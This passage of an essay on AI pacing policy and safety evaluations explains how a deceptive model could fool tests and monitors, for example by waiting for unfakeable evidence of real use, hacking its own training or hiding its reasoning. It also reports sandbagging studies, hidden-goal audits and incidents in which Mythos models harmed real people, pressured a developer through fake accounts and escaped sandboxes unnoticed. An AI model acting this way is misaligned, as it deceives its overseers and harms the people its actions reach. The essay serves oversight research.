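These conditions are meant to spare regulators from deciding what counts as safety research. A company could label its ordinary research "safety", but if it has to publish the results, its rivals get them too. Outside researchers are also unlikely to work on problems specific to one company's systems. Hubinger thought the rule would be easy to enforce because many employees know how their company uses its computing power and could report cheating.

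Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggested some numbers in a comment. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, has 100,000 chips and uses about half of them for research, which was Kokotajlo's estimate for real companies. His version of the law would divide them as follows:

- 60,000 chips to serve customers;
- 15,000 for internal safety research, fully open to the public;
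- 10,000 for outside safety researchers, who would have access to Alder's latest internal models;
- 15,000 for everything else, including large training runs and research to make models more capable.

Alder's unrestricted research would fall from about 50,000 chips to 15,000, a 70% cut. Kokotajlo guessed that AI progress would slow to about half its current speed, while internal safety research would get two to four times as much computing power.

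A formula of Greenblatt's gives a similar answer. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to estimate how fast a company improves its methods:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If Alder's research compute falls to 30% of its old level and its research labour stays the same, progress slows to 0.3^0.45, or about 58%, of its former speed. But AI systems now do part of that labour, and they run on the same chips. If labour also fell to 30%, progress would slow to 30% of its former speed. Kokotajlo's guess of half lies between these two figures.

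The formula also supports his claim that small-scale cheating would not be worth the risk. If Alder secretly moved 1,000 chips into unrestricted research, its research would go only about 3% faster. It would have to hide 10,000 chips to go about 26% faster, and far more people would notice.

Kokotajlo applied his law only to American companies, and expected each of them to still spend more on capabilities than any Chinese company. Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times China's AI computing power. At that ratio, the 15% of American computing power available for unrestricted research would be 1.35 times China's total. But Parrack also considers a case where China pools its chips and American companies do not. If three equal companies held all the American computing power, each would have 0.45 of China's total for unrestricted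 research, slightly less than a single Chinese project using half of China's chips.

Another commenter asked what was wrong with simply stopping research. A supporter of Hubinger's proposal replied with algebra. Suppose that, at the current pace, dangerous AI is *x* years away and making it safe will take *y* years. If a policy multiplies the speed of capabilities research by *c* and the speed of safety research by *s*, safety arrives first when *y/s* is less than *x/c*. For example, if dangerous AI is 4 years away and safety is 10 years away, halving the speed of capabilities research and doubling the speed of safety research would put dangerous AI 8 years away and safety 5 years away.

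The supporter feared that a global ban would do worse on this measure, because people who broke it would probably neglect safety. The questioner replied that a ban would also allow time for other things, including finding ways to keep the ban in place. The questioner had never seen anyone make a serious case that a ban was unachievable, although Anthropic's strategy seemed to be based on that claim. The supporter mainly argued that a ban would destroy trillions of dollars of value and that enforcing it might take military action. Neither side had evidence about how governments would respond.

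Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean (2026) developed the idea further in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They proposed that independent auditors verify how companies use their computing power, and that capabilities research be limited to 15% of it. They estimated that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI speeding up AI research faster and faster) by one year. They thought a year was probably too little to prevent AI takeover, and wanted governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

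### Why Hubinger changed his mind

In autumn 2026 Hubinger partly withdrew the proposal. He still thought shifting computing power away from capabilities research was a good idea, but only if developers also needed regulators' permission to use a new frontier model inside the company (internal deployment). He now considered that requirement more important.

He argued that limits on computing power are hard to explain to the public because they are several steps removed from the danger, and that a regulator has no obvious way to choose the right percentage. He also worried that a limit might stop working just when it mattered most. As AI systems get better at AI research, a company could make very fast progress with even a small share of its chips. He thought keeping the newest models out of that research would interrupt the process more directly.

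This also fills the gap that Mythos Preview exposed. Rules about public release do not affect what a company does with a model before releasing it, or with one it never releases.

Critics disputed most of these reasons. One thought the case for a compute limit was easy to explain: chips make AI smart, and smart AI could be scary, so fewer chips should go toward making it smarter. This commenter agreed that any percentage above zero would be somewhat arbitrary, but considered this a minor problem.

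In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean (2026) judged a cap on AI R&D compute to be about as good as a fixed delay on internal use, or slightly better. A cap slows research more than a delay at first, but less later on. They would use both if politics allowed. Hubinger agreed about this trade-off but gave more weight to the later period.

The case for limiting chips also depends on how much of the current acceleration comes from the models themselves. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was responsible for 80% of the past year's speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because the company also had much more computing power for research. A lower share strengthens the case but does not settle the matter, since Hubinger was concerned about later models that might contribute much more.

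Some critics objected to having safety tests decide how long a model waits. A model that does no harm itself might still be dangerous to use, for example if it helps the company make discoveries that another country steals and uses to build superintelligence. A company could also go at full speed and have to stop only when its models were almost dangerous. This objection applies equally to Hubinger's 2023 plan.

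Another commenter pointed out that much of the direct risk of takeover arises while a company is training a model, before deploying it anywhere. Training also involves giving the model many coding tasks. An outside inspector would struggle to tell whether the model was doing those tasks as training or as part of the company's research.

The critics also disagreed about exceptions for safety research. One wanted to block internal use only for capabilities research, so that safety, security and product teams could keep using new models. Another expected pacing to fail because companies would insist on large exceptions for "safety research" that could hardly be told apart from their other research. That commenter preferred a blunt rule requiring companies to use at least 95% of their computing power for outside customers. Such a rule would also leave little for real safety experiments, which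 need a lot of computing power. Delaying new models would hinder those experiments less, because new models do not yet speed up safety research much.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had suggested in August 2026 that governments start with simple limits and work towards a maximum level of risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might cap it at, say, 1% a month. Campos had asked for a figure like this in 2023. That is still an enormous risk, because three companies each at the limit would reach a combined chance of about 40% in 17 months. The AI Futures Project warned that companies would put pressure on the assessors, and that a government could use such subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked.

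### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's views had also changed since 2023, when he said the call to pause did not make much sense to him. In his 2026 essay *We must pace the frontier*, he argued that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In a second part, he proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for internal AI research. He compared the wait to a control rod slowing a nuclear reaction. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait.

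Dewi Gould and J Bostock tested this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. At the 60-day ratio, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months. It would probably require a longer one, since the 60-day wait produced less delay per day of waiting than the 14-day wait.

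On this estimate, Amodei's mechanism falls well short of the year or two he wanted. Like the 2023 plan, it also starts with one company's promise, which the company can later withdraw. A fixed wait is at least easy to write into law, because it ends on a set date regardless of the test results. Hubinger's regulator could keep a model out of use for longer, but would need a way to judge when the model was safe to use.

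## Whether understanding of a model can be tested

Hubinger's plan works only if somebody finds a way to check how well a developer understands its model. He explained why in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* and, later that year, in *When can we trust model evaluations?*.

### Why watching a model is not enough

In the later post, Hubinger sorted tests by what has to be true before anyone can trust the result.

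| Kind of test | What evaluators do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, with no extra training | Give the model tasks and record what it does | The model is not trying to fool them |
| Behaviour after reinforcement learning | Reward the model for succeeding at the task, then measure how well it does | The model does not avoid succeeding so that there is nothing to reward ("exploration hacking") |
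| Behaviour after training on examples | Train the model on examples from the same pool as the test questions | The model cannot steer its own training ("gradient hacking") |
| Understanding | Examine the developer's reasons for trusting the model | Hubinger wrote "???" |

Extra training makes a test much harder for a model to cheat. Hubinger thought gradient hacking would be so difficult that evaluators could probably trust training on examples until models were well beyond human ability. He made an exception for models that can edit their own weights or store commitments in a database.

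A later experiment mostly supports him. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an auditing game on sandbagging. One team trained some models to underperform deliberately, and another tried ten methods of detecting them. The second team could not reliably tell which models had been trained this way. Training on the task did bring out the hidden ability, even with a single correct example, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform.

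Extra training cannot reveal a model's intentions. Evaluators who have trained a model to answer questions about biological weapons still don't know whether it would ever choose to help build one. To learn that, they have to observe the model without the extra training, and a deceptive model can then behave well whenever it detects a test.

A cautious model could even treat every situation as a test until it saw something that no tester could have faked. Hubinger's example, taken from Christiano, is the two factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody could factor in 2023. A model can check the factors by multiplying them, but an evaluator who doesn't know them can't show them to it. A model that misbehaves only after seeing the factors will therefore pass every test.

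One commenter asked why it should be easier for a model to recognise real use than for researchers to fake it. Hubinger answered that checks like this exist, so a model that looks for them can use them. Testing therefore can't rule out a model that waits for such strong evidence of real use before doing harm, but that model would also miss most of its chances to do harm. Hubinger also pointed out that a model might learn to reason about its training before it can carry out such checks, which would give researchers a chance to catch it.

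Having the model inspect itself doesn't solve the problem. Suppose evaluators train it to find deception in other models and then ask it to examine its own workings. If it is deceptive and nobody has noticed, it can infer that the evaluators have no examples of its kind of deception. It can therefore report that it found nothing, and the training will not correct it.

### What a developer would have to show

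In an understanding-based evaluation, evaluators would judge the developer's explanation of its model. Hubinger wanted a standard that accepted any method of understanding the model, not only mechanistic interpretability. The standard would become stricter as models became more capable, and it would cover worst-case rather than average behaviour. He was not sure that anyone had yet understood any model well enough to rule out dangerous failures.

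He considered several ways to run such a test and found a problem with each:

- In causal scrubbing, a developer states which parts of a model produce a behaviour. Evaluators scramble the activity that the explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the behaviour survives. A developer could pass by saying that the whole model matters, since there would be nothing left to scramble.
- In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another looks for it. This shows whether the searchers' tools work, but not whether a developer understands some other model.
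- A developer could predict how its model will behave in new situations. But it could do this by training a similar model and watching it, which requires no understanding, and nobody can safely test the prediction that matters most.

Redwood Research was already working on the weakness in causal scrubbing. Its researchers penalised explanations that involved more of the model and let an adversary try to show that the supposedly unimportant parts mattered.

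In a follow-up comment, Hubinger suggested asking developers to remove a fault from a model only by deleting training data. Success would be evidence that they knew what the model was learning from each piece of data. When a reader pointed out the cost of retraining a frontier model, Hubinger agreed that literally doing this was too expensive, but expected that researchers could find a good approximation. He also suggested that, if AI progress was slow enough, it might be enough for a developer to explain exactly why each past failure had happened. That standard would be demanding, but it relies on the early failures being survivable.

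Hubinger distinguished understanding a model from checking whether somebody understands it. Regulators could adopt a sound test of understanding while interpretability was still unfinished, even if nobody could pass it yet. He did not want to put one into RSPs in 2023 because he expected any test written then to measure the wrong thing, and companies would have learned to pass it.

### Objections to leaving the test blank

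One commenter worried that the demand for concrete tests would lead researchers to measure whatever was easiest. The commenter had seen this in neuroscience, where people studying attention record reaction times and brain activity while changing the number of green blocks on a screen, but many of them privately admit that they still don't know what attention is. Similarly, as AI safety researchers accumulate passed tests, everyone could come to believe that the field understands more than it does.

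Hubinger replied that he was asking for concrete tests of capabilities only, and had said openly that tests of safety did not exist. He thought it unfair to criticise his plan for relying on an unsolved problem, because every plan did. Another commenter answered that criticising an assumption is useful even when the critic has no better plan.

Admitting the gap protects against a false sense of security at first. But once a company has an expensive model waiting for approval, it has a strong incentive to accept the first test that looks adequate.

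Hubinger wanted governments to require tests of understanding once good ones existed. Collman objected that whether a test exists has nothing to do with whether it is needed. Collman argued that governments should impose the requirement before models become dangerous, and that scaling should stop if nobody can meet it. Hubinger repeated that a definition written too early would be easy to game.

A commenter then proposed that the policy specify what the test must establish and who must approve it, without specifying the test itself. For example, it could require approval from at least two of three sceptics, David Krueger, Wei Dai and Abram Demski. The commenter thought that without something like this, every page of an RSP should carry a warning in huge red letters that the policy was not enough to ensure safety.

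This answers much of Hubinger's argument for waiting, because a company can't train a model to pass a test that the judges have not yet accepted. It would also make the halt automatic if the judges never agreed. The difficulty is getting companies to sign. One participant in the same discussion guessed that most companies would refuse to let Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, decide whether they could train a model.

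### Finding a goal that somebody planted

Hubinger later helped run the kind of auditing game he had described. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They gave it documents describing 52 invented errors, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model learned to exploit them, and the researchers trained it to hide this goal.

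Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what its goal was. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the goal using interpretability tools, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find the goal.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues tried to automate this work in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). Their AI investigator found the same hidden goal in 10–13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. A second tool built tests for a suspected behaviour that distinguished altered models from normal ones 88% of the time. A third searched widely for strange behaviour and found seven out of ten planted examples.

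These results are good evidence that access to a model's internals and training data helps, but much weaker evidence that a developer could pass Hubinger's gate. The researchers could check the investigators' answers because they had planted the goal themselves, but a regulator looking at a new frontier model wouldn't know the right answer. If the investigators find nothing, the model may be safe or they may have missed something. At the success rate in these results, a single AI investigator would usually miss a hidden goal.

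### Interpretability in release decisions

Anthropic now uses interpretability when it assesses models for release. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated behaviour tests. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for "evaluation awareness". A score of 6 or more meant that the model's internal activity showed it treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

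This is useful to know, and a test of behaviour alone could miss it, since a model's suspicions need not appear in its output. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. The model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real.

AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figure counts how often the model considered the possibility, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 43%. It does mean that almost none of those tests showed how the model acts when it hasn't considered that it might be in a test.

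An earlier incident shows why the direction of the effect matters. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

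Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The investigators therefore advised evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model seems to think it is in a simulation.

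This came close to testing Hubinger's suggestion that developers explain past failures. Two expert teams investigated the same incident in detail, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may be better at noticing tests. Developers would have to settle that question to meet a standard that required them to explain exactly what had gone wrong.

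Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closest to the explanation Hubinger wanted from developers. In it, the company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects most of their behaviour. It bases the second claim on its experience with earlier models, training processes that researchers deliberately designed to go wrong, the particular training it used, and its alignment tests. It also admits that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

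But Anthropic both makes this argument and decides whether it is good enough. Outside reviewers from METR based their assessment only on the company's internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the newer model's misalignment risk was low, but complained that judgments about the RSP's risk categories still came down to "vibes".

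No law or company policy yet requires a developer to pass a test of how well it understands a model before scaling or deploying it. The American and European rules call for companies to assess severe risks but do not specify how well a company must understand its model.

### Testing whether a monitor would catch it

Hubinger's more recent proposal is less demanding. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, he suggests that companies use a new model internally only if it can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. He would start with a joint statement by the companies, or a requirement to publish related information, rather than a full ban.

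The proposal responds to a change in how companies argue that their models are safe. Hubinger thinks the most important claim in their risk reports is that models can't yet hide serious sabotage. This is true largely because models need to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, to do anything very difficult, and a monitor can read it. "Neuralese", reasoning that a model carries from step to step as internal numbers instead of words, would remove that protection. Training a model to keep suspicious content out of its chain of thought could also remove it, because the model might learn to hide its plans.

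Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, wants to use a new model for its own research. Evaluators give the model an ordinary programming job and tell it to secretly carry out a difficult act of sabotage at the same time. A second model of similar ability monitors it, using whatever interpretability tools Alder uses in practice. The evaluators try hard to bring out the first model's ability to deceive. If the monitor doesn't catch the sabotage, Alder can't use the new model until the monitor improves or Alder reverses whatever made the model's reasoning harder to read.

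This avoids having to judge the model's intentions, because evaluators only ask whether the model could fool the monitor. A commenter from Redwood Research had recommended this approach in 2023 because they doubted that interpretability would soon show what a model would try to do. They thought that precautions against a model trying to cause harm could support "barely acceptable" safety arguments, meaning a 1–5% chance of doom each year, for AI of roughly human ability. They thought the approach was unlikely to work for models far beyond human ability.

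Evaluators can already measure part of how well people understand a model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning, and METR published *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) a month later. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers still poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work.

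The trend is also bad. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网科技 gives several of the results:

- Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.
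- Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- In the weakest simulated sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried. The figure for earlier models was below 15%.

Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor saw only the model's actions, while Hubinger would also let a monitor read the model's reasoning and use interpretability. The monitor also caught almost every escape that needed the most complex actions. The result shows that a monitor which sees only actions is becoming much less reliable, but not that Mythos 5.2 would fail Hubinger's test.

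One reader of the proposal doubted that the companies' argument still held, because monitoring had recently failed to prevent several serious incidents. Hubinger's test would at least replace the companies' general claim with a test result that could block a model.

The main reply to Hubinger was that companies should agree not to build neuralese models. Under his proposal, staff would argue about the test after spending months on a model they badly wanted to use. They could dispute whether evaluators had tried hard enough to bring out its abilities, or whether a small improvement to the monitor was enough. Retraining would be extremely expensive, so they would probably settle for a partial fix. The sabotage tests would also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody had thought of, whereas readable reasoning can reveal problems that nobody was looking for. The critic would have liked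 both commitments, as well as published monitoring results checked by an outside body.

Hubinger thought it would be easier to stop the next neuralese model once there was clear evidence that the previous one was hard to monitor. The critic answered that this evidence might come too late. A new design might do no more unwritten reasoning than the old one at first, but improve faster with each generation. By the time anyone noticed, the company might have invested too much in the design to give it up.

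The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives advice closer to the critic's position in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It recommends that, other things being equal, developers prefer designs in which models must write out long chains of thought, until interpretability offers similar insight.

Commenters disagreed about whether a ban on designs would be easier to enforce. One thought "neuralese" was too vague a term for a binding rule and preferred Hubinger's test. Another pointed out that a rule could instead limit the number of sequential reasoning steps a model can take without writing anything down. That number has a precise mathematical definition, and an inspector could check it from the model's design before the company paid to train the model. But such a rule would not stop models with permitted designs from getting better at unwritten reasoning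 as companies scaled them up.
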